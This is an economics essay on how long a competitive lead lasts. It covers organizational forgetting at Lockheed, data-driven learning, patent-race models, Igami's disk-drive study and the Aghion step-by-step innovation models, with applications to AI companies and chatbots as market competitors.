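The follower is certain to catch up only if experience lasts. Benkard tested whether it does, using Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it made between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labour per plane had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed, but then it started to rise. An ordinary learning curve cannot account for the rise, and neither a strike in 1977 nor changes in the rate of production explained it.

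Benkard's explanation was that Lockheed was forgetting. In the model, a firm carries about 96 percent of its experience into the next month and adds the planes it built this month. At that rate, only 61 percent of a firm's experience survives a year. Allowing for this decay removed more than three quarters of the error in the standard model. Some of the remaining error came from a new version of the plane, because it shared only about 70 percent of its production tasks with the earlier one.

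Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it repeatedly laid off workers and later trained new ones. Its contract with the machinists' union also gave senior workers first claim on better jobs, so filling one opening could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Forgetting is probably slower in chip factories, where more of the learning goes into machine settings and less into workers' skills, so the 61 percent figure may not apply far beyond aircraft.

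Forgetting shrinks an old lead. At Lockheed's rate of 4 percent a month, a head start of 100 planes falls to 61 after a year and about 9 after five years. But forgetting can also protect a leader that keeps selling more than its rival. At the same rate, a firm that makes one plane a month levels off at 25 planes of experience, where it forgets as much as it learns, and a firm that makes two a month levels off at 50.

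Suppose learning stops at 50 planes. The smaller firm would reach that level in about four years without forgetting, and its costs would then match the leader's. With forgetting, its experience stays at 25 planes or below, and on a 20 percent learning curve the leader's costs remain 20 percent lower as long as the leader sells twice as much.

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) adds forgetting to a model of competition like Cabral and Riordan's. Each firm gains know-how when it makes a sale and may lose some in any period. This gives a leader an extra reason to cut its price, since a follower that loses a sale also loses the chance to replace know-how it forgets. Forgetting can therefore lead to lasting dominance by one firm where both would otherwise have ended up equally good. If forgetting is fast enough, however,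 neither firm gets far down its learning curve and there is little advantage to defend.

The model often has several equilibria, so the same learning and forgetting rates may lead to a shared market or a dominant firm, depending on what the firms expect of each other. The outcome may also depend on buyers, who in these models usually take the best current offer and ignore its effect on future competition. *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that each buyer expects to receive a share of buyers' future gains. Even a modest share eliminates many of the equilibria, and competition is more likely to last in those that remain.

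An airline that will need more planes in ten years has a reason to keep a second manufacturer in business, but buyers with bargaining power don't always help the follower. In *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power*, Deng, Jia and colleagues (2026) modeled buyers who negotiate prices and found that moderate bargaining power often strengthens the leader's incentives relative to the follower's, because the leader expects its lead to last longer.

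### Learning from users' data

Software firms learn from use as well as from production. Each driver who uses Google Maps sends back traffic data, which improves the predictions for others. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled this as a learning curve that raises the product's value instead of lowering its cost. In their basic model, two firms compete on price, and all customers buy from the same firm in each period. A firm that has served them for N periods offers a value of u + f(N), where u is the product's value without data and f(N) is the value the data adds.

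The winner is the firm with the higher value of

u + (1 − δ)·[f(N) + δ·f(N + 1) + δ²·f(N + 2) + …]

where δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. This is an average of what the firm can offer now and in every future period if it keeps winning, with more weight on the near future. A firm that wins once will keep winning, because it gains data and its rival doesn't.

If two firms have equally good products and identical learning curves, the one with more data wins unless neither has anything left to learn. Different curves can reverse this. Suppose an incumbent's data adds 10 to the value of its product and can add no more. An entrant starts with no data, but its better algorithm adds 2 per period for ten periods, up to 20. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the discounted average of the entrant's added value is 11.7, so it wins despite starting 10 behind. It has to charge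 a very low price at first and make up for this later. If δ is 0.8, its average is 7.1 and the incumbent wins.

The entrant needs to be able to attract its first customers with a lower price. Hagiu and Wright show that if both products had to be free, customers would choose whichever was better at the time, and in this example the incumbent would always win. That may matter in markets such as web search, where people already pay nothing and an entrant can't easily undercut the leader.

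How long a head start lasts therefore depends heavily on how long the curve keeps rising. A smart thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, and Hagiu and Wright suggest in *Is knowledge power?* that this is one reason Nest, which made the first ones, soon faced strong competitors. Self-driving cars keep learning for much longer. Moderate use may be enough for 90 percent accuracy, but the last fraction of a percent, which includes rare events such as dust storms, takes far more data and is worth far more because lives depend on it.

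Rivals may also get the same benefit without those users. They can buy similar data, as a Tokyo start-up did when it acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software that detects shoplifting. They can copy any improvement they can see in the product. Sometimes a better algorithm makes the old data unnecessary. Speech-recognition programs used to improve as each customer trained them on their own voice, but newer programs, which many companies now offer, start from existing databases and need little or no such training.

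What a firm learns about one customer may be of no use to anyone else, in which case it gives that customer a reason to stay but doesn't help attract new ones. A firm's position is strongest when it also learns things that improve the service for other customers. People who expect to be reluctant to leave later will then want to join the service they expect others to improve, so expectations matter as they do for technical standards. Even so, Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, consider these network effects usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

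A regulator could raise s directly by making the incumbent share its data, but this can backfire. An entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer discounts now to win customers. If the entrant raises its price, the incumbent can raise its own. In Hagiu and Wright's model, consumers lose overall when the entrant's product is good enough that the entrant would have offered large discounts without data sharing, but not quite good enough to win without the data.

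### Does usage data protect AI companies?

Hagiu and Wright include chatbots among their examples of products that improve with use. Developers can train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, so a company with more users could in principle build a better model and attract still more users.

Recent writers disagree about how much this matters. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, dispute the idea that a few companies will corner generative AI by controlling data. They note that developers trained many leading models on publicly available data, but also describe the opposing concern that larger models may need more, and more varied, human feedback. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling who will generate and receive data in future, as Google did in search, which suggests that the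 stock of data is the wrong thing to look at.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, future data also matters more than data already collected, but this can favour an entrant with a better algorithm. Radsch's argument is strongest where the leader controls access to customers, because such an entrant may never get the users it needs to learn from.

Both papers argue about competition policy, and neither establishes how much a model improves with each additional user. Search provides closer evidence. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improved with more data on previous searches and that personal information was especially valuable. But a search engine has to learn which pages satisfy people who type a given query, whereas a language model can answer many questions it has never received because it was trained on a large body of general text.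 The history of speech recognition suggests that such general training can make a leader's user data much less valuable.

A chatbot that remembers its user's projects and preferences may still be hard to leave, which would help a company keep its customers even if their conversations didn't improve the model for anyone else. A developer could test whether conversations improve the model by training copies of it on feedback from, say, one million and ten million users and comparing the results. If the second copy were only slightly better, the leader's data would give it little advantage over a rival with a tenth of the users. The strength of this kind of learning is also one of the assumptions in RAND's model of two competing AI powers.

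## Patent races and hard disk drives: whether the leader or the challenger invests more

Firms can learn from production without trying to, but they choose how much to spend on research. A leader that spends more than its challengers will probably still be ahead when the next product arrives, while one that spends less may lose its place to a firm with no existing sales to protect. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect leaders to do either.

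Suppose an incumbent earns $10 million a year from a monopoly on its current product. A patent on a better product would raise this to $16 million. If an entrant gets the patent instead, the entrant will earn $7 million a year, and the incumbent will earn $4 million from the old product.

| Who gets the new product | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
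| The incumbent | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| The entrant | 4 | 7 | 11 |

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does, because the invention displaces profit the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 now and would earn 16 with the new product. It would gain only 6, while an entrant with no existing profit to lose would gain 7. The effect is larger for bigger inventions. If the new product were so good that nobody would buy the old one, the entrant would gain 16 and the incumbent would still gain only 6.

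Arrow's result is about inventions that cut costs, and it doesn't hold for every new product. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, explain that the monopolist never gains more than the outsider if the new product is simply better than the old one. But if the new product suits different tastes, the monopolist can gain more, because it sells both products without competing against itself. In the example, that might raise the incumbent's profit to 18 instead of 16, so it would gain 8 while the entrant would gain 7.

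Arrow also assumed that nobody could challenge the monopolist. Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery treated the contest for a patent as an auction won by the firm willing to spend most on research. An incumbent that wins will earn the monopoly profit of 16 a year. If it loses, it will earn 4, not 10, so it will pay up to 12 a year to win. The entrant will pay only 7. Economists call this the *efficiency effect*, in which the incumbent has the stronger incentive because keeping a monopoly is worth more than a rival gains by entering. The incumbent will pay 5 more because the monopoly profit exceeds the two firms' combined profit of 11 by that amount. Since competition usually lowers combined profits, the incumbent usually wins.

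An incumbent may want a patent it will never use. Suppose it earns 10 as a monopolist, the new product is no better than the old one, and each firm would earn 4 if they competed. The incumbent would pay up to 6 to keep the product off the market, while the entrant would pay at most 4 to sell it.

### Two ways around the incumbent

The auction result assumes that there is only one patent to win. *Patent Races as Bidding Games* shows that when any one of several patents would let the entrant into the market, the incumbent has to win them all to keep it out. With two such patents and the same profits as before, the incumbent would have to outbid the entrant's 7 twice. That would cost 14 to protect something worth 12, so it would do better to let the entrant in. If new patents become available every year, the incumbent also has to keep paying.

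Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection, which is that firms can sell patents. If the entrant wins, the patent is still worth 12 to the incumbent and only 7 to the entrant, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Say they would agree on 9.5. Winning the patent is then worth 9.5 to the entrant. It is also worth 9.5 to the incumbent, which would otherwise have to buy it at that price. The two firms have equal incentives whatever price they would agree on, so the better researcher wins. The incumbent keeps its monopoly either way, but it no longer has a reason to outspend a more efficient rival. (A competition authority might forbid the sale, which would restore the incumbent's stronger incentive.)

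### When nobody knows who will succeed

In an auction, the incumbent knows that it will lose its monopoly unless it outbids the entrant. By contrast, in the model in Reinganum (1983), *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, each firm's spending gives it only a chance of making the discovery, and the incumbent keeps earning its current profit until one of the firms succeeds. An incumbent that succeeds sooner therefore gives up that profit sooner.

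A short calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each firm makes the discovery at a rate of h a year, and the interest rate is r. While the race continues, the incumbent's position is worth the equivalent of

(10r + 16h + 4h) / (r + 2h)

a year. This is an average of what it earns now, what it will earn if it wins and what it will earn if it loses. The entrant's position is worth 7h/(r + 2h). (Research costs reduce both by the same amount if the firms spend equally, so they cancel out.) Immediate success would raise the incumbent's profit to 16 and the entrant's to 7. The incumbent's gain from success therefore exceeds the entrant's by

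[r × (6 − 7) + h × (12 − 7)] / (r + 2h)

The interest rate is the weight on Arrow's comparison (6 for the incumbent against 7 for the entrant), and the rate of discovery is the weight on Gilbert and Newbery's (12 against 7). The entrant therefore has the stronger incentive to invest when discovery is likely to be far off, because the replacement effect dominates, but the efficiency effect dominates and favors the incumbent when discovery is likely to come soon.

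At an interest rate of 10 percent, the two firms' gains are equal when h is 2 percent a year. Research rarely has so little chance of success, so with these profits uncertainty alone would seldom reverse the auction result. The share of the market that the winner takes decides which firm invests more. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the winner earns 16 and the loser earns nothing. The top line becomes r × (6 − 16) + h × (16 − 16), which is negative for any h. The market will have a single seller whoever wins, so the efficiency effect disappears and only the replacement effect is left. Reinganum proved that the incumbent invests less than the challenger when the winner takes all or nearly all of the market.

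Incumbents should therefore put more into modest improvements than their challengers do, and less into products that would make their own obsolete. But the replacement effect can disappear. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* models a race that anyone can enter, in which the incumbent commits to its research spending before the others choose theirs. Outsiders keep entering until the last one expects no profit. If the incumbent spends more, fewer outsiders enter, and the discovery arrives no sooner on average. Since the incumbent's research doesn't shorten the life of its existing profits, those profits give it no reason to spend less.

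### Why a small lead can end a race

In these models a single discovery decides the race, but most research projects take many steps, so a firm can be ahead before anyone has won. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower give up.

In the first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both continued until one made the discovery, each would expect a loss. Research loses money at first, but once a firm has enough experience, continuing is worthwhile even if its rival never quits. The firm that started earlier reaches this point first, and from then on the follower can expect only losses. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts.

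The follower might be only a day behind and have nearly an even chance of winning if it competed, but it stays out because it can never become the favourite. Each day of research adds the same experience to both firms, so the follower remains a day behind for as long as the leader continues.

The result changes when the follower can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues first added a preliminary invention that a firm must make before starting on the final one. A follower that gets lucky with the preliminary invention becomes the leader, and its rival may then drop out. This gives the follower a reason to compete, at least for a while.

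The challenger can also jump ahead if the leader doesn't immediately see what it is doing. In another of their models, each firm advances zero, one or two steps in each period without knowing its rival's choice. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader expects the follower to give up, it will save money by taking a single step. But then the follower could take two steps, tie, and have an even chance at the prize. If the leader takes two steps, the follower cannot win and should give up. Each firm could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so both have to randomise. The leader takes two steps with probability 0.76, which makes the follower's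 expected gain from competing 0.24 × 50 − 12 = 0. The follower gives up with probability 0.86 and wins the prize less than 2 percent of the time.

A follower that is two steps behind quits at once. Even if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, it will still be one step behind, a position worth nothing to it. Firms keep competing only if they are level or one step apart. As the delay before each firm sees the other's progress approaches zero, even a follower one step behind always quits.

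In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found the same kind of result for races where progress is certain. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival makes a difference only in the first stage, if at all. The firm that starts closer to the finish does not always win, because the outcome also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

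Two years later they added uncertainty. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), a lead no longer ends the race, because the follower keeps trying. The leader makes more effort, though, so the lead still tends to grow. Both try harder as the gap narrows.

### Why the leader tries harder

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives a reason why a leader might try harder than its rival even if leading is worth no more to it than catching up is worth to the rival. Firms compete hardest when they are level, since each can then either gain the lead or fall behind. If the follower catches up, both firms therefore face an expensive contest, which gives the leader more reason to stay ahead and the follower less reason to close the gap.

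Suppose it is worth 10 to be ahead next year, 5 to be level and 0 to be behind. Each firm will spend 1 on research next year if one of them is ahead, and 2 if they are level. After these costs, the three positions are worth 9, 3 and −1. The leader will lose 6 if its rival draws level, but the rival will gain only 4. (In the last period there is no future contest to avoid, and both make the same effort.)

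Rasmusen never published the paper because he decided that too many similar ones were appearing. Some of them reached the opposite conclusion, that the follower tries harder and the lead keeps changing hands. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) tried to identify what determines which of the two happens. They found that competition tends to move towards the state in which the two firms' combined profits, after research costs, are higher.

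The *joint-profit effect* is that the leader has more at stake than the follower when the gap between them raises their joint profits, and less when it lowers them. Suppose two firms earn 5 each when they are level, and 12 and 1 when one is ahead. The gap raises joint profits from 10 to 13, as it does for Cabral and Riordan's firms. The leader would lose 7 if the gap closed, and the follower would gain 4. If the leader earned only 7 and the follower 1, the gap would lower joint profits to 8. The leader would then have 2 to lose and the follower 4 to gain, so the gap would tend to close.

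Research costs also influence the race. Once a lead is as large as it can get, both firms can work less hard, and the prospect of lower costs may draw them towards that state. Expectations matter too, because the firms' effort both shapes the competition and depends on where they expect it to go. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found cases in which this feedback made the follower work harder, even though every other effect favoured the leader. Knowing the profits may therefore not be enough to predict which firm will invest more.

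### When the follower gambles

All these explanations concern how much firms spend. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, found that a lead can grow even when both firms spend the same amount and their joint profit is constant. (Here *increasing dominance* means that the gap between the firms tends to widen.)

In Cabral's model, each firm chooses between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together. For example, two laboratories testing the same ceramic as a superconductor will get the same result. If they choose different lines, one can succeed while the other fails.

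Suppose the better line of research succeeds half the time and the other 45 percent of the time. If both firms follow the better one, the gap never changes. If the follower switches to the other line, it has a 22.5 percent chance (0.45 × 0.5) of narrowing the gap and a 27.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.55) of falling further behind. Switching loses ground on average, but it is the follower's only way to catch up. The leader has more to lose than to gain from a change in the gap, so it prefers to copy the follower's choice, as the leading boat in a two-boat race copies its rival's course.

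In equilibrium both firms randomise, and the leader chooses the better line more often, so the gap grows on average. This holds only if the two lines are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it and the gap stays the same. Cabral's main proof also applies only once the leader is far ahead, and a race among three or more firms might turn out differently.

### Which markets favour the leader

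Whether the leader or the follower has more reason to invest also depends on the kind of investment. Wibbens (2021), in *The Role of Competitive Amplification in Explaining Sustained Performance Heterogeneity*, simulated two firms that repeatedly invest to lower their costs. When the investment was like a factory, which can serve only so many customers, the follower usually had more reason to invest, and the firms became more alike. The leader often had the stronger incentive when the investment was like a patented process, which a firm can apply to all its output at no extra cost, because a better process is worth more to a firm that sells more.

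High unrecoverable costs also favoured the leader, as did rapid wear or obsolescence. A resource that wears out quickly is expensive to maintain, and the follower may decide it isn't worth the cost. Rapid wear can therefore protect a leader, as forgetting can in the learning models. Wibbens warns that these markets are also dangerous for a leader that becomes careless, because a challenger that gets ahead will benefit from the same incentives.

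Laboratory evidence gives these theories only limited support. An experiment also called *Racing with uncertainty* tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Competitors who were level invested more towards the end, as the model predicts, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as they progressed. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. People may find it hard to reason backwards from the end of a race, or may dislike giving up. Firms with large research budgets may do better, but records of real firms rarely show what each one expected to gain.

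### Why disk-drive makers switched late

Hard disk drive makers are the best-known case of leaders who fell behind. The management scholar Clayton Christensen made the industry famous in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which describes successful firms that lose their markets to newcomers with a new kind of product. Drives shrank from 14 inches in diameter to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and different firms led at different times. Only about half of the established firms ever moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants.

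In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tried to measure how much of this delay came from the replacement effect. The study covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a firm's sales of new drives could replace its sales of old ones. The data come from an annual trade report that recorded prices, shipments and every manufacturer in the world, including firms that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one.

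In the 2013 draft of the paper, Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two drive sizes as prices and capacities changed. Igami then worked out production costs from prices and the firms' incentives, much as Irwin and Klenow did for memory chips. Together these gave the profit that each type of firm would earn with any number of competitors. Finally, Igami built a model in which firms look ahead and decide each year whether to stay, leave or start making the new drives, and estimated the one-off cost of starting by finding the values that made the firms' actual decisions most likely.

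In the estimated model, the share of entrants that had adopted the new drives averaged 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of incumbents over the first half of the period. Igami then removed one incentive at a time and reran the model.

| Simulation | Entrants' lead over incumbents in adopting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All incentives present | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
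| Firms ignore their influence on rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same starting cost | 51.7 |

Igami removed the replacement effect by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could make new ones. This cut the gap by about half. In the published version, which has revised estimates, the replacement effect accounts for at least 57 percent of the gap.

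Incumbents would have switched even later without the efficiency effect, their wish to get in before rivals. In the model, an incumbent's chance of switching in a given year rose to 37 percent in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were already making the new drives, and the efficiency effect no longer hurried incumbents because one more entrant could not expect to recover its starting cost.

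Igami estimated that entering the new market cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost entrants, at 1.99 against 4.60. People often blame an incumbent's delay on bureaucracy or habit, but those should have made entry more expensive for incumbents. The entrants' figure also includes the cost of setting up a company, and a firm that left the industry could recover 4.00. Subtracting that amount suggests that the innovation itself might have cost an entrant only 0.60, so the estimates don't show that incumbents were better at innovating.

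The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Part of it may arise because the model requires entrants to enter the year after they appear or give up, while incumbents can wait. The model also assumes that firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs for the whole period. If incumbents underestimated the market for small drives, as accounts of the innovator's dilemma often suggest, the model would attribute their delay to something else.

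Some firms that were late to make the new drives survived. At the peak, seven incumbents and ten entrants were making them. By 1998, four of those incumbents and three of the entrants remained, and all the firms that had made only old drives were gone. Rodime, a Scottish company, was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983. Three years later it surprised the industry by patenting the very idea of a 3.5-inch drive. Some rivals paid for licences, but others fought the patent in court. In 1991 Rodime announced that it would file for bankruptcy and stop making drives.

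Igami also simulated a rule, announced in advance, that only the first firms to adopt the new drives could ever make them. Seven of the eleven incumbents then switched immediately, and no entrant got in. The incumbents would have lost just as many sales of old drives as before, but waiting now meant losing the new market for good. This matches the theory, in which the replacement effect matters less under that threat.

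It is unclear how far these results apply to other industries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that Christensen's initial research rested mainly on disk drives, and that scholars have seldom tested whether the theory holds in general. Igami's study tests it carefully, but in the same industry. The entrant's choices may also affect how long an incumbent waits. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant can delay or prevent the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

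### Search engines and chatbots

A search company that develops a chatbot faces a similar choice. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, much of it shown beside search results, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at those results. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but the company didn't open a general chatbot to the public until 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

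The replacement effect predicts this order of events. Before a rival has a chatbot, the search company compares 16 with the 10 it already earns. Afterwards it compares 16 with 4, so it has a stronger reason to hurry. But Google may also have feared that wrong answers would damage its reputation, or thought that chatbots cost too much to run. We can't tell these explanations apart from the dates alone. Igami needed many years of data on prices, sales and the firms that considered entering to do so for disk drives, so the role of the replacement effect in search is still conjecture.

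Companies whose main business is AI models have less to protect beyond sales of their earlier models, and their rivals could release something better within months. In the calculation based on Reinganum's model, a high rate of discovery favours the incumbent. With h at 50 percent a year and the same invented profits, the incumbent gains 6.0 from success and the challenger 3.8. A leading AI company might therefore have a stronger incentive to invest than its challenger, unless the next model is so good that its developer takes the whole market. In that case, the challenger has the stronger incentive.

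Wibbens's model isn't about AI, but AI seems to meet some of its conditions for a growing lead. A company can serve many customers with a trained AI model, it cannot recover the cost of training, and the AI model soon becomes obsolete. But serving those customers takes many computer chips, which are more like the factories that help a follower catch up. Nobody can tell from Wibbens's model alone which matters more.

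It is also unclear whether a lead in AI would make followers give up. Companies have unreleased AI models, so rivals may learn of each other's progress late, and in Fudenberg and colleagues' patent-race model such delays keep a close follower in the race. Most of these race models also assume that a firm can advance only through its own research. A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries has much less reason to quit, even if it has no chance of making them first.

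## Imitation and catch-up between firms and between countries

Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, and a follower that copies quickly can stay close to a leader. The *imitation rate* is how fast followers close a gap by copying, not counting their own original research. The economist Philippe Aghion and several co-authors included it in models of *step-by-step innovation*, in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with the leader before it can get ahead.

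### Level rivals and laggards

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, describe industries with two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. Each step cuts a firm's costs by the same percentage. If a leader took a second step, the follower would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and remain one step behind, so the leader has nothing to gain from research and does none.

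When the two firms are level, each takes a step at rate x₀. When one is ahead, the follower catches up through its own research at rate x₁. Research at rate x costs x²/2, so each further increase in the rate costs more than an equal increase before it. The follower also copies the leader at no cost, at the imitation rate h, so it catches up at a total rate of x₁ + h.

A leader earns a profit of π and its follower earns nothing. Level firms earn (1 − Δ)π each, where Δ measures competition. It is 1/2 if they collude perfectly and share π between them, and 1 if they compete until neither makes a profit. Ignoring interest, the firms' best choices satisfy

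x₀²/2 + h·x₀ = Δπ

x₁²/2 + (h + x₀)·x₁ = (1 − Δ)π + x₀²/2

Competition encourages level rivals because Δπ is the profit that a level firm gains by pulling ahead. More competition reduces what the firm earns now but not what it would earn as leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the "escape-competition effect". For a follower, the gain from drawing level is (1 − Δ)π, which shrinks as competition increases. (The last term reflects the follower's chance to try for the lead once it is level, but this never outweighs the loss.)

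Suppose a leader earns 8 percent of the industry's sales and a follower that only copies catches up at a rate h of 0.1 a year. The follower would then take ten years on average to catch up.

| | Full collusion (Δ = 0.5) | Some competition (Δ = 0.65) | No collusion (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm (share of sales) | 4% | 2.8% | 0 |
| Research rate of each level firm | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
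| Research rate of a follower | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average length of a lead | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.9 years |
| Share of time the firms are level | 39% | 33% | 25% |
| Advances in the best technology per year | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.154 |

Competition makes a lead start sooner and last longer. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, firms are level more of the time, and more competition makes level firms work harder to innovate. When competition is strong, one firm is more often ahead, and the leader does no research while the follower has little reason to do any.

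### How much imitation helps

Raising the imitation rate shortens leads, but by less than one might expect, because followers that can copy do less research of their own. With Δ at 0.65 and the other figures unchanged, the model gives:

| Imitation rate (h) | Follower's own research rate | Average length of a lead | Share of time the firms are level | Advances in the best technology per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
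| 0 | 0.19 | 5.2 years | 23% | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 4.2 years | 33% | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.8 years | 74% | 0.141 |

Raising the imitation rate from 0 to 0.1 raises the follower's catch-up rate by only about 0.05, because the follower's own research slows by the other 0.05. A little imitation still speeds up progress, because firms work hardest when they are level and imitation brings them level more often. With a lot of imitation, the firms are level most of the time, but neither works very hard to gain a lead it would soon lose.

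*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) found the same pattern when a leader could get any number of steps ahead. A little imitation almost always raised growth, except when competition was already close to its maximum. As imitation became extremely easy, growth fell to zero.

In that version, a follower can close the whole gap with a single success, however far behind it is. If each step is small and the firms' products differ, a follower four steps behind does about four times as much research as one a single step behind, because it has about four times as much to gain. If the products are identical, only a leader makes a profit, so catching up is worth almost nothing and followers do very little research.

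### Evidence for the inverted U

Aghion and colleagues tested the 2005 model with data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. The sample contained every firm whose name began with A to L, plus those with large research budgets. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations, and competition by how low an industry's average profit margin was.

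Patenting was highest in industries with a profit margin of about 5 percent, and lower in industries with larger or smaller margins. Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from government policy. They found the same pattern with these changes, which included the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by Britain's competition authority.

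In more competitive industries, the average firm was also further behind the most productive one, as the model predicted. One might have expected a smaller gap, since competition should drive out the weakest firms.

The simple model cannot explain how steeply patenting falls at high levels of competition. In the model, innovation never falls more than about 11 percent below its peak, whatever the values of h and π. On the curve Aghion and colleagues fitted to the data, patenting is 20 percent below its peak at a profit margin of 2 percent and 44 percent below at a margin of zero.

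Later studies disagree about whether the inverted U exists. Correa reanalysed the same data in *Innovation and competition* (2012) and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases. Before the break, more competition went with more innovation, and afterwards there was no relationship. The inverted U came from combining the two periods.

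Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that British rivals might be more evenly matched than American ones, in which case the model could fit both countries, but this was an assumption. Correa and Ornaghi's paper of the same name found faster technological progress in more competitive American manufacturing industries. In Swedish data, the inverted U appears when competition is measured by market concentration, but not by profit margins.

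The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), after two of the original paper's authors won the Nobel prize. He replaced the original curve with one that could also level off or keep rising, and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 percent. But this estimate depended on assuming that all 17 industries had a curve of the same shape. He was also still concerned about how well patents and profit margins measured innovation and competition.

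Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", although on average more competition tends to go with more innovation. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper. Their survey describes mixed evidence from competition policy. Innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of American cartels found more innovation while the cartels operated than after prosecutors suppressed them.

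The escape-competition effect therefore has reasonable support, but the evidence that competition discourages followers is weaker. For understanding how long a lead lasts, the finding that gaps between firms are wider in competitive industries matters more than the exact shape of the curve relating competition to innovation, but researchers have examined that finding much less.

### Has imitation slowed in the United States?

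Since about 1980, new firms have made up a shrinking share of American businesses, and young firms employ a smaller share of workers. Jobs move between firms less often, and firms' growth rates have become more alike. Economists call these changes a decline in business dynamism. Meanwhile, sales have become more concentrated in the largest firms, profits and mark-ups over cost have risen, and workers receive a smaller share of output. The productivity gap between leading firms and the rest has also widened.

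Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for a common cause in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023). They fitted a model with leaders and followers in each industry to American data. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, they used it to compare four possible causes: corporate taxes, government subsidies for research, the cost of entering a market, and the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. Slower spread of knowledge accounted for at least half of the decline in dynamism.

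A lower imitation rate can produce all these trends. Followers take longer to draw level, so more industries have a clear leader, and leaders charge higher mark-ups. More of the industry's income then goes to profits and less to wages. Followers that are far behind invest less, and potential entrants see less chance of taking the lead. Fewer jobs move between firms because firms overtake each other less often. In the earlier example, cutting h from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the share of time that firms spend level from 74 percent to 33 percent. Higher entry costs directly explain why there are fewer new firms, but not why existing followers have fallen further behind.

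Akcigit and Ates also have more direct evidence that knowledge is spreading less. Much of this evidence comes from patents, which have become more concentrated in the firms that already own the most. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) raises the possibility that leading firms hoard patents to keep rivals from using an idea. But the concentration could also be a result of dominance, because a firm that has pulled ahead for some other reason will probably file more patents too.

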